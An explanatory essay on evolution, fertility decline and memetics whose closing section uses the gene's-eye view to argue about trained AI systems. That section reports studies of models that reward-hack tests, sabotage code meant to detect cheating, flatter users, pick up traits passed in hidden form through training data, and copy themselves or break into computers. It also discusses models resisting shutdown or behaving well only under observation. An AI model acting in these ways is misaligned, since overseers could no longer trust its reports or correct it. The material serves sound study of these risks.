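Growing up in a small family brought clear social advantages. Cohort members from families with one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than those from families with seven or more, after adjustment for their parents' social position and other differences. Some of the advantage reached their grandchildren. But people who had more children had higher estimated fitness, with no sign of levelling off even in the largest families.

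Sweden had no famine in this period, so small families might still be adaptive if their greater wealth protected their descendants in a disaster. But disasters would have to come fairly often, and the advantage would have to last until they came. Suppose that lines of large families grow by half in each generation while richer lines of small families stay the same size, and that a disaster then kills 90 per cent of the first and 20 per cent of the second. If the disaster comes after five generations, the large-family line falls from 7.6 times its original size to 0.76 times, just below the other line's 0.8. If it comes after six, the large-family line remains larger. In Sweden the advantage faded quickly. Parents' social position explained 11.2 per cent of the variation in their children's education, 3.2 per cent in their grandchildren's and 1.6 per cent in their great-grandchildren's.

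### Why families became small

Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues think people have small families, even if these don't increase fitness, because parents have an evolved tendency to invest in their children's abilities for as long as the investment brings benefits. In their later paper, *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* (2002), they argue that this tendency used to increase fitness because hunter-gatherers' wealth was nearly all food. Well-fed women conceived more easily, so extra food led to more children without anyone planning it. Money doesn't affect ovulation this way, and modern employers pay so much for skills that parents can keep investing in a child for decades.

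In the simplest version of their model, the number of children is

n = I / x

where I is the parents' total income and x is what they spend on each child. Parents with an income of 120 units who spend 20 on each child can raise six. If their income doubles but schooling raises the cost of each child to 120, they can raise only two. This can explain why rich people don't have more children, since those who gain most from education also spend most on it. The Swedish data fit, because having few siblings helped most in families that were already well off.

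Another explanation is imitation. People copy successful people, and in a modern economy those who reach prominent positions have often postponed having children to study and work. Others may copy their small families along with the habits that made them successful. If so, people's fertility should depend on those around them as well as on their own circumstances. Heidi Colleran and colleagues found in 2014 that women in rural Poland had fewer children where their community was more educated on average, even after accounting for the women's own education.

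Kevin Laland and Gillian Brown have defended a third view, that selection gave people a desire for sex and no strong need to control family size, because sex reliably led to children until there was effective contraception. This can help explain why fertility stays low now, but it can't easily explain the timing of the decline, which had begun in most of Europe and North America by 1920, four decades before the contraceptive pill.

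The investment theory has difficulty explaining France's early fertility decline. As Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge, French fertility fell at the beginning of the nineteenth century, long before that of most neighbouring countries, although France was not the first country to industrialise. This favours a cultural cause for the start of the decline, though schooling may have become more important later. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* sorts the theories by whether they address the origin, spread or maintenance of low fertility, and some apparent rivals explain different things.

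These explanations attribute different aims to people who have the same number of children. Some parents of two might want the best education for them, might be doing what their friends do, or might never have wanted a large family, while others wanted more children. Kaplan and colleagues think that many educated couples delay having children so long that they have fewer than they planned. So we can't assume that people with few children intended to have so few, or that people with many intended to spread their genes.

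### Where behaviour still follows fitness

Behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour varies with local conditions, have found many cases in which people behave roughly as if maximising fitness. According to *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries*, studies of small-scale and traditional societies have often found that people with more food, livestock or status have more children, though many other studies have found no link or the reverse.

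Even rich countries don't fit Vining's description entirely. In the Swedish cohort, men from higher-status families had more children than other men, mainly because men from poor families more often had none. *The reproductive ecology of industrial societies* found that US women with higher incomes tended to have fewer children, but those with more accumulated wealth were more likely to have more.

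Pérusse's *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies* (1993) suggests how the old link between men's social status and their number of children could have disappeared without any change in what people want. Pérusse found no correlation between the two in a modern society. But higher-status men had more sex, enough that they would probably have had more children without contraception and monogamous marriage. This is what one would expect if people are adaptation executors, whose desires stay the same even when acting on them no longer leads to more children.

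Symons thought that counting children was a poor way to study the mind, even when behaviour does serve fitness. People who step out of the way of trucks surely leave more descendants than people who don't, but humans didn't evolve a mechanism specifically for detecting trucks, and the correlation doesn't help us find out how people see one coming. An adaptation can even correlate with having fewer offspring. If fever evolved to fight infection, the people with the highest fevers may have the fewest children because they are the sickest.

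This is a good objection to inferring motives from reproductive success, but it is weaker against behavioural ecologists who only want to predict behaviour. If herders with more animals have more children across many societies, that is worth knowing whatever the herders' motives are.

### Whether selection will raise fertility again

Small families may not last, because selection favours whatever inherited traits now lead people to have more children. Imagine ten women, of whom two have no children, two have one, three have two, two have three and one has four. They average 1.8 children each. But the average among their 18 children is to have a mother with 2.67 children, because large families contribute more children. If daughters inherit a tenth of the difference between 1.8 and 2.67, through genes or upbringing, the next generation will average about 1.89 children each.

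In 2019 Jason Collins and Lionel Page included this sort of inheritance in population forecasts and concluded that fertility in rich countries would tend to rise, making the world's population larger than the United Nations expected. Selection can work quickly enough to affect such forecasts. On Île aux Coudres, an island in Quebec, women's age at first birth fell from about 26 to 22 over 140 years, and Emmanuel Milot and colleagues concluded in 2011 that part of the change was genetic.

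But inheritance may be weak. In the Swedish cohort, people from families with seven or more children had only 0.05 standard deviations more children than people from the smallest families, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Current global status of male reproductive health* suggests that genes for poor fertility may also survive better than before, because couples want fewer children and clinics help infertile couples conceive. Social change can also be much faster than selection. The world average fell by about one birth per woman in the generation after 1990, more than ten times the rise in the example.

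Even if fertility recovers, it may not be because people want more children. Alleles that make people long for babies would spread, but so would alleles that make them careless with contraception.

### Stanovich's rebellion

When Dawkins wrote that we can rebel against our genes, Midgley asked who the rebels could be if genes had made us. The psychologist Keith Stanovich gave the fullest answer in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004). He divides the mind into a large set of automatic systems, which respond quickly to particular cues, and slower, analytic reasoning, which can override these responses and consider what would happen if we acted differently.

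Stanovich says the automatic systems keep us on a short leash, because they tie particular responses to particular cues that mattered in the past. Analytic reasoning gives us a longer leash by letting us work out how to pursue general goals, such as status or safety, much as Dawkins's chess program works out its own moves. A person with this freedom can find that what is good for them isn't what would spread their genes.

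Stanovich wants people to evaluate their desires as well as reason about how to satisfy them. He thinks such reasoning isn't enough by itself, because the Efe smokers were already good at it. He borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of a second-order desire, a desire about one's own desires. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want it. Noticing this conflict gives the smoker a reason to change one desire or the other.

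Stanovich compares questioning one's own desires and values to repairing a ship at sea, an image from the philosopher Otto Neurath. The sailors can replace any plank as long as they stand on others. Similarly, people can use one set of values to question a particular desire, then question those values later. They can do this even though selection, upbringing and culture supplied all their desires and values, which answers Midgley's question.

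But Stanovich's kind of rebellion needn't reduce anyone's fitness, and people often reduce their fitness without rebelling:

| | Helps to spread the person's genes | Doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Follows an urge without examining it | Comforting a crying baby | Walking nine hours for tobacco |
| Acts on a goal after examining it | Giving up smoking and living to raise more children | Deciding against children to have more time for other things |

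Dawkins's example of a small rebellion was contraception, but many couples use it just to have sex without having another child, and both the desire for sex and the reluctance to have another child may have evolved. A couple who asked themselves whether they really wanted children would come closer to rebellion in Stanovich's sense, whether they decided to have none or six.

Symons's argument makes the word "rebellion" doubtful even for these couples. He denied that there is a "fitness-maximizing track" from which people can stray. A hand with six fingers departs from the usual human design, but a person who doesn't maximise fitness does not, because maximising fitness was never part of that design and no designer wanted it. Someone who gives up smoking after careful thought has overcome a real craving. Someone who decides against children may have to overcome a longing for a baby, or disappoint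 their parents, but has no desire for genetic fitness to overcome unless they are one of the few people who have it.

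## Memetics and the idea that culture uses minds as vehicles

In the last chapter of the 1976 edition of *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins proposed that tunes, catchphrases, fashions and beliefs are also replicators, which he named memes. Memes pass from brain to brain by imitation. He used the celibacy of Catholic priests to show that an idea can spread even if no gene for it could. A gene that made its carriers celibate would normally die out with them, but celibacy has lasted for centuries among priests. Priests teach boys who haven't yet decided what to do with their lives, and Dawkins suggested that a priest with a wife and children would have less time and attention for this. If each celibate priest inspires 1.2 boys on average to follow him, and each married priest inspires 0.9, celibacy will spread through the priesthood even though celibate priests have no children.

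Dawkins also quoted a comment on his draft by the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, who wrote that planting a meme in someone's mind turns the brain "into a vehicle for the meme's propagation". The celibacy example doesn't establish Humphrey's claim, because it shows only that a belief can spread without spreading the believer's genes. That is not very surprising if people don't aim at fitness anyway. A priest may care more about his calling than about having children, and so spread the belief for his own reasons.

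### Minds made of memes

The philosopher Daniel Dennett took the idea further in *Consciousness Explained* (1991). Children pick up words, arithmetic and the habit of talking silently to themselves, and these reorganise their brains. Dennett concluded that a human mind is largely what results when memes turn a brain into a better home for memes. So he thought it was a myth that an independent mind exists from the start and decides which memes to let in.

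The psychologist Susan Blackmore went further in *The Meme Machine* (1999). She argued that once our ancestors could imitate, the best imitators had an advantage and made more attractive mates, so the spread of memes led to selection for bigger brains. She also proposed that the self is a cluster of memes, which she called the "selfplex". Ideas attached to a self tend to spread because people repeat and defend an idea more readily if they think of it as something "I believe". Dawkins had written that we can rebel against our replicators, but in Blackmore's view there is no separate self that could rebel. In *Gene and Meme* she calls people "meme machines" and says that being beneficial is just one of many ways for a meme to survive.

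### What counts as one meme

Supporters of memetics never agreed on what memes are. According to Chvaja's *Why Did Memetics Fail?* (2020), some thought memes were inside the head, for instance as patterns of connections between nerve cells, while others thought they were outside it.

The size of a meme is also unclear. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, use the example of Cinderella. A storyteller who changes "a sad young girl" to "an unhappy young girl" preserves the plot but alters the sentence, so the retelling is a faithful copy if the meme is the plot and a mutation if it is the sentence. It is also hard to separate a meme from its effects in the way one can separate a gene from the leg it helps build. A written recipe for lasagne resembles a gene and the dish resembles its phenotype, but someone may work out how to make lasagne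 by tasting it, without seeing a recipe.

A defender of memes can answer that genes, as Williams defined them, have no fixed size either. This is fair, but Williams could define a gene by how long it lasts because cells copy DNA so accurately. The anthropologist Dan Sperber denied that people copy ideas in anything like the way cells copy DNA.

### Sperber's objection

Sperber argued in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000) that items can be very similar and linked by a chain of causes without any memetic inheritance. For B to be a copy of A, the information that makes them similar must also come from A. Laughter fails this condition because people who laugh when they hear others laugh already know how to.

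He illustrated the point with a line of people, each of whom looks briefly at the previous person's drawing and tries to reproduce it. If the first drawing is a meaningless scribble, errors pile up and it soon changes beyond recognition. A five-pointed star lasts because everyone in the line already knows what stars look like, so each person recognises the star and draws one, even if the previous person's was crooked.

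Scott-Phillips (2017), in *A simple (experimental) demonstration that cultural evolution is not replicative, but reconstructive*, turned Sperber's thought experiment into a real one and reached the same conclusion. If people reconstruct a tradition instead of copying it, we can't explain why it lasts by how accurately they copy, and have to explain why some things are easier to reconstruct than others.

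Sperber and his colleagues use the term "attractor" for a type of item around which versions cluster. *Four misunderstandings about cultural attraction* (Scott-Phillips, Blancke and Heintz, 2018) compares an attractor to an average life expectancy, which describes a population and doesn't cause anything, although the name "attractor" suggests a force. Calling Little Red Riding Hood an attractor means that its many tellings stay similar, and the causes of that similarity still have to be found.

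Boudry (2017), in *What's in a meme?*, accepts that Sperber's criticism is valuable but defends replication as a matter of information. The drawings show how such a defence might work. A person who knows 64 equally likely shapes, and draws a star after seeing one, has received 6 bits of information about which shape to draw. The choice of a star was therefore passed down the line, even if each person supplied the five neat points from memory. In this modest sense the star was copied, but the original drawing contributed little of the detail, much as the mouse gene set off the growth of an eye whose details came from the fly.

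### Copying and reconstruction in the laboratory

Psychologists study the question with transmission chains, a controlled version of the game of telephone. In *Many Mickles Make a Muckle*, the first person in each chain learned the personality traits of eight women and eight men and tried to recall them for the next person. The women and the men had identical sets of traits, but as people passed on what they remembered, the traits drifted towards gender stereotypes. The stereotypes can't have come from the original material, so people must have supplied them.

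*Biases in cultural transmission of information about a minimal ingroup* describes other chains, in which people passed along information about how common various traits were in two groups. By the tenth person, the answers had gathered around four points: a trait was common in both groups, rare in both, common in only the first, or common in only the second. Where a chain ended depended strongly on where it began, so people simplified what they heard but still passed on some of it.

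People can also copy one feature of an action and reconstruct another. Strachan, Curioni and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the relative contributions of copying and reconstruction processes in cultural transmission*, taught 32 non-musicians a 12-note tune on four drums. All of them first watched a musician play it plainly. Half then learned it from a video of him teaching it, in which he played more slowly and with longer pauses. The other half learned it from a video of him performing for an audience, in which he exaggerated the rhythm but kept to about his normal speed. Those who learned from the teaching video copied its slow tempo, but both groups' rhythm was closer to the plain version than to the one they had practised with. The experiment covered only one step of transmission, so we can't infer from it how the tune would change over many steps.

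Whether a feature is useful also seems to affect how faithfully people copy it. *Copying fidelity of functional and non-functional features in ni-Vanuatu children* reports on chains of children in Vanuatu who built marble runs from blocks. On average, a block's shape had a 63 per cent chance of lasting to the seventh and final stage, while its colour, which makes no difference to how a marble rolls, had only a 9 per cent chance.

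Some skills can hardly survive without close copying. As Acerbi and Mesoudi point out, getting nine of the ten steps of a Windsor knot right doesn't make the knot 90 per cent correct. Sperber's account works well for stories and drawings of stars, which people can repair from what they know, but less well for knots.

### Adaptation without faithful copying

Sperber and others argued that if people don't copy ideas accurately, selection among ideas can't produce lasting traditions or gradual improvement. Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, accepted for the sake of argument that copying is inaccurate and built three models to show that the conclusion doesn't follow.

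In the first, people's beliefs about the moon lie on a scale from 0 (a conscious being with moods) to 1 (a big rock). Mixed views are hard to hold in mind, so learners drift towards whichever end is nearer. Nearly everyone soon holds one of the two extreme views, which then behave like rival alleles. If learners are 5 per cent more likely to learn from someone who thinks the moon is a rock, the formula for the fast deer applies, with w at 1.05 and v at 1, and the rock view grows from 40 to 90 per cent in about 53 rounds.

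Nicolas Claidière and Sperber objected that in this model nobody moves from one end to the other. If people sometimes do, the view favoured by weak selection may not prevail. Suppose that in each round 10 per cent of those who hold the rock view switch to the other, while 2 per cent switch back. Even with the same 5 per cent advantage, the rock view settles at about 23 per cent of the population.

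The second model shows how a group can preserve an idea that its members often misunderstand. Suppose everyone starts with belief A, but learners have a one-in-five chance of mistaking A for B, or B for A, each time they observe someone. If each learner copies one person, A falls to 80 per cent in the first round and 54 per cent by the fifth. If each observes ten people and adopts whichever belief seems more common, choosing at random if tied, A falls only to 98 per cent in the first round and then stays at about 97. A group that starts with B will keep B in the same way.

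In the third model, N learners all try to imitate the most skilled person, perhaps a canoe maker. No copy is ever exact. A learner's most likely result is α points worse than the model's, but results vary by an amount that depends on β, so a few learners do better than their model by luck. The average skill then changes in each round by

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Henrich used a model of how people copy skills to explain how Tasmanians could have lost complex technologies after their population fell. When α, the average loss in copying, is 4 and β, the spread of copying errors, is 1, average skill falls by about 1.1 points a round with 10 learners but rises by about 1.2 with 100, and the break-even point is about 31 learners. Inaccurate copying can raise average skill if the mistakes are more varied, because this gives a better chance of an improvement.

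These models refute the claim that adaptation needs replicators. They don't show how often real traditions work this way. The third model also assumes that learners can tell who is best, and the improvement in canoes depends on that judgement.

### Half a billion Facebook posts

Adamic, Lento and colleagues (2014), in *Information Evolution in Social Networks*, tracked 4,087 texts that Facebook users posted more than 460 million times in all. Most of the posts date from between April 2009 and October 2011, when Facebook had no "share" button and people had to copy and paste. One text began "No one should die because they cannot afford health care" and asked readers who agreed to post it for the rest of the day. People posted this exact version over 470,000 times, but they made a new change in 11 per cent of all copies of the text. At that rate, a version has a 31 per cent chance of being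 copied ten times in a row without a change.

A few versions of each text became far more popular than the rest. Adamic and colleagues found that a model in which no version is better at spreading than any other fitted most of the texts well. In the model, every post is equally likely to be the next one copied, and every copy has the same chance of containing a change. Versions that appear early then get a large lead by luck. So we can't infer from an idea's popularity alone that anything about the idea made it popular.

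The text also underwent some selection. Versions with a challenge of the form "95% of you won't copy this, but the 5% who are kind will" were copied 10.98 times on average, compared with 7.05 overall. People also changed the health care text to suit their politics. On a scale from −2 for very liberal to 2 for very conservative, those who posted the health care version averaged −0.87. A version that began "No one should die because Obamacare rations their healthcare" appealed to people who averaged 0.96. Versions about zombies, wine and beer fell in between.

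*The Effects of Evolutionary Adaptations on Spreading Processes in Complex Networks* (2018) notes that the share button has since made this sort of copying obsolete. A shared post is an exact replica, so social media fit Dawkins's picture more closely than conversation did.

### What became of memetics

Research on memes, as Dawkins and Blackmore understood them, has mostly ended. The *Journal of Memetics* published 41 original studies between 1997 and 2005, then closed for lack of good submissions. Kate Distin published *The Selfish Meme* in 2005, but she called her next book *Cultural Evolution* and explained in an appendix why she had given up the word "meme". In 2019 Blackmore wrote on her website that she "might as well give up on memetics" if it did not differ from ordinary cultural evolution theory.

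Chvaja blames the field's origins in the argument against group selection. Dawkins's followers had learned from that argument to look for discrete units that spread for their own benefit, so they concentrated on defining the units and insisting that memes needn't help their carriers. Meanwhile the biologists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, and later Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, adapted the mathematics of population genetics to culture without insisting that culture comes in discrete units, which gave their successors predictions to test.

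This research kept much of what Dawkins had proposed. It treats culture as a population of variants, some of which become more common, and it allows for customs that reduce people's fitness. For example, people who imitate successful people with small families may have fewer children themselves. But it treats such customs as one possibility among several, and it distinguishes choosing between existing ideas from changing an idea while learning it. Sperber's school mainly studies the second process. Acerbi and Mesoudi think the two groups differ mostly in emphasis, and that researchers should measure how much each process contributes in a given case.

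### Whether people are vehicles for their beliefs

Midgley thought that memes distracted people from better explanations. She argued that to understand why people dance, we should ask what dancing does for them. A memeticist can reply that a dance may spread *because* people enjoy it, so the two explanations are compatible. But then the enjoyment explains the spread, and calling the dance a meme adds nothing. Memetics is more useful when a message does nothing for the people who pass it on. One of the Facebook texts warned that a dead girl would come to the reader's bed with a knife unless the reader posted the text elsewhere. The only benefit of posting it was relief from a fear that the text itself had caused.

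"Vehicle" is a reasonable description of someone who gives in to that threat, but a poor one of someone who compares two ideas and keeps the better one. A deer doesn't inspect its alleles and discard those that make it slow. Wolves do the selecting when they kill slower deer. A person who hears two explanations of an illness and rejects one is selecting too, and is therefore part of the environment in which ideas succeed or fail. Blackmore also gives people this second role when she describes them as machines that "select" memes.

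Dawkins made a similar distinction in his 1993 essay *Viruses of the Mind*. He compared religions to computer viruses and scientific ideas to useful programs, which spread because people evaluate and recommend them. He may have been unfair to religious believers, many of whom have thought hard about what they believe. But the distinction is sound, and it means a theory of memes can't treat all minds as vehicles in the same sense.

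Dennett and Blackmore could answer that the standards people use to judge ideas are memes too, and many probably are. Children learn from others to check a sum by adding the column again, but a child who has learned this will reject a wrong total however many classmates repeat it. The habit came from culture, and it makes the child's belief depend on the numbers. Like Stanovich's sailors, who stand on some planks while they replace others, a person can use one borrowed standard to test another.

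We can test which description fits by giving people new evidence and seeing whether they respond to it. Someone who believes a remedy works because it seemed to cure people should lose confidence when a careful trial finds no effect, while someone who recommends it only because everyone else does may carry on as before. Counting copies won't separate the two, because each person who passes something on adds one to the total, whatever their reason. Some of the people who posted the text about health care had probably thought about the issue for years, while others may have wanted to please a friend.

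## The gene's-eye view as a precedent in arguments about trained AI systems

Natural selection favors reproduction, yet it produced people who mostly aim at other things. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) cite this as a precedent for two conclusions. The first is that a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can be more than a text predictor even though its makers trained it to predict text. The second is that a model may develop goals its makers never intended.

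### "Only" predicting the next word

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, or parameters. To train it, a company feeds it an enormous amount of text in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point the model gives a probability to every possible next token. A procedure called gradient descent then nudges each parameter in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. The usual training objective is to make

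L = −log₂ q

as small as possible, where q is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If it gives "chicks" a probability of 1/8 after "The bird fed its", L is 3 bits, and if training raises the probability to 1/2, L falls to 1 bit. Companies then train the model in other ways, such as rewarding answers that people rate highly. Some people think these are just extra layers on a machine that "only predicts the next token".

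The blogger Scott Alexander answered them in February 2026 in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. Evolution selected our ancestors for survival and reproduction, but a student solving a maths problem is thinking about the maths, not about sex or how good grades lead to a good job, then money, then children. Similarly, Alexander argues, prediction shaped the model's parameters, but the model's calculations need not look like guesses about which words usually go together.

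The formula supports him, because it has no term for how the model arrived at q. Suppose the training text contains 8,100 of the 810,000 possible sums of two three-digit numbers. A model that memorised those sums and a model that learned to add could have the same loss, L, on all of them. But the first could answer only those sums, 1 per cent of the total, while the second could also work out the rest. Knowing that both models were trained to predict the next token wouldn't help anyone tell them apart.

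Researchers have to look inside a model to find out how it works. Alexander describes a study by a team at Anthropic, which makes Claude, of how the model predicts where a line of text will break. Claude has to compare the number of characters already on the line with the expected length. The team found that it represents these quantities as positions on curves that twist through six dimensions, and compares them by rotating the curves. Nobody could have worked that out from the training objective. But the task was still prediction, so the study is evidence about Claude's methods and not about any aims it may have.

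Alexander's argument shows that being trained to predict doesn't mean a model only predicts. It doesn't show that a particular model understands maths, since the model that memorised its sums went through the same training. He also admits that his analogy is slightly off, because in his scheme evolution corresponds to the companies that design models, and training corresponds to what a person learns in a lifetime.

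### The same precedent as a warning

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI much more intelligent than humans would probably cause our extinction, and they base part of their case on evolution. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from the book's online supplement, argues that selection gave squirrels a simple urge to hide nuts. A squirrel that hid nuts because it wanted descendants and understood that winter was coming would need a sophisticated brain, and squirrels had to survive winters long before they could have evolved one. The supplement also mentions studies in which beavers plugged holes when they heard running water but ignored visible leaks that people had made silent.

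Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent likewise tends to strengthen whatever mechanism most easily improves a model's score. Their example is that training often rewarded models for flattering users, and some models kept flattering people who were losing touch with reality. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent AI to end up with many such badly aimed drives. These would become dangerous once the AI had the technology to satisfy them in new ways, just as our liking for sweet things became harmful once we could make sweets.

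The comparison between flattery and human departures from fitness is imperfect, because a flattering model is doing what its training rewarded, whereas a couple using contraception may be doing something that selection never favoured. The model departs from what its developers wanted, because they rewarded the user's approval but hoped the user would benefit. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that the training data often fits "help the user" and "get the user to say you helped" equally well.

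Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion also needs much more support than Alexander's. Alexander needs only one case in which a selection process produced thoughts that weren't about what it selected for. They need to show that training will probably produce harmful aims and that developers won't manage to find and correct them, and one case can't establish that probability. A defender of the wider argument accepts that evolution is only one piece of evidence for it, in the discussion of *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

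### Whether training resembles evolution

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that human evolution is no evidence for a "sharp left turn", a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities suddenly outgrow its developers' methods for controlling its aims. Pope's main point is that evolution worked on two levels. Selection changed the genome slightly in each generation, while brains did most of the learning and then died. If a brain makes two updates a second for twenty years, it makes about 1.2 billion in the time selection takes to make one. Selection also never corrects a child who is learning the wrong thing, whereas developers adjust a model's parameters directly throughout training.

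Pope also rejects the usual claim that evolution "trained" humans in one environment and we now live in another. People today learn their habits throughout their lives from modern surroundings, not from those of Pleistocene hunter-gatherers, so ancestral and modern humans are more like two separate training runs. The difference between them therefore doesn't show that a single trained system will go astray when it meets something new. Pope compares evolution to a car company that used landmines as hubcaps. Its explosions would teach other carmakers almost nothing, and Pope thinks evolution's failures teach AI developers similarly little.

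This is a good reason not to use the gap between human aims and genetic fitness to estimate how far a model's aims will depart from its training. But "no evidence" is too strong. Babies like sweet tastes before they have learned much about food, so a modern child doesn't acquire that liking from scratch. At least this part of human motivation evolved under one set of conditions and now operates under another.

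In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also from the online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that gradient descent and natural selection differ greatly, but they think the differences make things worse. They argue that a human genome, at about 750 megabytes, is too small to hold a complete guide to when lying is safe. Making people really care about their friends was a compact way to make them look like good friends. Gradient descent adjusts billions of parameters directly, which leaves room for a vast number of patterns of friendly conversation without any friendliness behind them. They point out that a model can predict what drunk people will say without being drunk.

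That may be right, but it also weakens the precedent. If training differs so much from evolution that we can't expect it to produce kindness as evolution did, we also can't expect it to produce the equivalent of a squirrel's urges just because evolution did. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that the unpredictability carries over. But an unpredictable result could be harmless, so they need separate reasons to think it would be dangerous.

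The precedent shows that we can't automatically infer a product's aims from the process that made it, since one counterexample is enough to show this. It leaves open which aims a given model has, or whether it has any. Midgley had made much the same point about wolves.

### Experiments on trained models

Pope thinks we should mostly rely on evidence from AI development itself. He expects that training a model to do something in one situation mainly makes it do similar things in similar situations. Two experiments from 2025 show that it can be hard to say in advance what counts as similar.

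In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which someone asked for help with code and got code with security flaws, without any warning. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected ones, it gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

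They also trained a version in which the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. This model was trained on the same code but hardly ever gave hostile answers, so the effect depended on whether writing the flawed code amounted to tricking someone.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a program exit early so that it seemed to pass its tests. They then rewarded the model for passing tests on real tasks where such tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, which the training rewarded, but it also began to do things that the training had not rewarded. When the researchers gave it work on a project for detecting this sort of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per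 cent of the time.

In another version, the researchers told the model in its training instructions that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated on more than 99 per cent of the tasks, but its bad behaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Someone who saw only the rewards could hardly have told the two training runs apart, much as someone who counted only surviving chicks couldn't tell a parent that fed them out of fondness from one that fed them to stop the noise.

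The researchers deliberately taught the model about cheating, so the 12 per cent figure isn't an estimate of how often ordinary models would commit sabotage. It also doesn't show why this model did. The model may have had some lasting aim, or it may have been acting as a cheat would be likely to act in that situation. Both experiments measured behaviour, and either explanation could account for it.

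### Selection among AI systems

AI systems may also undergo selection, in which case evolution is more than an analogy. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that AI systems already meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, because models differ, people copy and develop some more than others, and new models resemble the ones they came from. He expected competition between companies and countries to produce selfish, power-seeking AI, since natural selection usually produces selfish creatures.

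Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI can meet the conditions but reject the conclusion. Dogs meet them too, and breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by not letting aggressive ones reproduce. Biologists usually call animals domesticated if humans control their reproduction. AI is domesticated by this test, because GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. Domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, however, because the result depends on what the breeders want. Some have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed lethal AI.

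Calling genes selfish doesn't support Hendrycks's inference. Boudry and Friederich point out that one could describe a cocker spaniel's genes as cunningly using its floppy ears to manipulate humans. Those genes are as selfish as any others in the technical sense, but that doesn't make the spaniel selfish. Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that if AI "goes feral", meaning that it copies itself without human control, many generations of competition could well favour systems that resist being switched off.

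The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels are more worried. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans decide what to copy, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry discusses two of their examples. One is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and parasites evolved among them. The other is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code. Müller and colleagues think this system is edging towards an ecosystem. Boudry replies that humans chose the coding tests that determine which agents have descendants.

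Müller and colleagues also object that farmers breed cattle for traits that don't make them harder to control, such as the taste of their milk, whereas companies breed AI for intelligence. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any human without becoming harder to control. But chess isn't much of a test, because a chess program can only choose moves on a board, while an AI agent that writes and runs software can do many more things that its owner might want to stop.

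Breeders can also get traits they didn't mean to select. *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* (2026) points out that when people buy the models that please them, they select for sycophancy as well as usefulness. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that developers will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. If a model fails disastrously once in 100,000 uses, there is about a 90 per cent chance that 10,000 tests will reveal no such failure. If people then use the model a million times a day, it will fail disastrously about ten times a day.

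A model that understood the tests might also behave well only while developers were watching. Boudry and Friederich call this objection circular, because a model would already need selfish aims to have a reason to hide them. They are right that the objection can't explain how selection first produces selfishness. But selfish aims could come from elsewhere, such as training, and selection on visible behaviour might then fail to remove them.

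Müller and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems copied themselves without anyone explicitly asking them to, and in which they broke into other computers to do so. They acknowledge that evolution didn't produce these abilities, but think the abilities could let uncontrolled evolution begin. Boudry, too, would ban the release of self-replicating agents.

### Replicators and wants

If selection does act on AI, we can ask what the replicators are. In *Darwin's LLMs*, Turtel proposes that they are the traits and patterns of parameters that make people more likely to copy a model, rather than whole models. This follows Dawkins's distinction between genes and bodies, but it fits poorly when someone simply copies a model, because all its parameters are copied together, like the genome of an asexual species.

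Traits can spread separately, though, when developers train one model on another's output. In a 2025 study that Turtel mentions, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model on the numbers. The second copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before this training and about 60 per cent afterwards. The effect generally didn't appear when the two models started from different parameters, which limits how far a trait could spread this way.

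Turtel stresses that traits that cause more copying will become more common whether or not a model wants copies of itself. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, thinks the lack of a link between a model's behavior and its copying also bears on what the model wants. Genes have "interests", in his sense, because their effects change how common they become. He argues that a model in use has nothing similar at stake when it misleads someone, so it only appears to deceive.

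But an animal can want things when nothing of that sort is at stake. Mules are almost always sterile, so getting hay doesn't help a mule pass on its genes, yet a hungry mule wants hay. Boudry could answer that the mule inherited its hunger from horses and donkeys, whose hunger helped them reproduce. That would make wants depend on a history of feedback, and a language model also has such a history from its training. He may still be right that this history didn't give the model any wants, but he can't show it by pointing out that the model has nothing to gain now.
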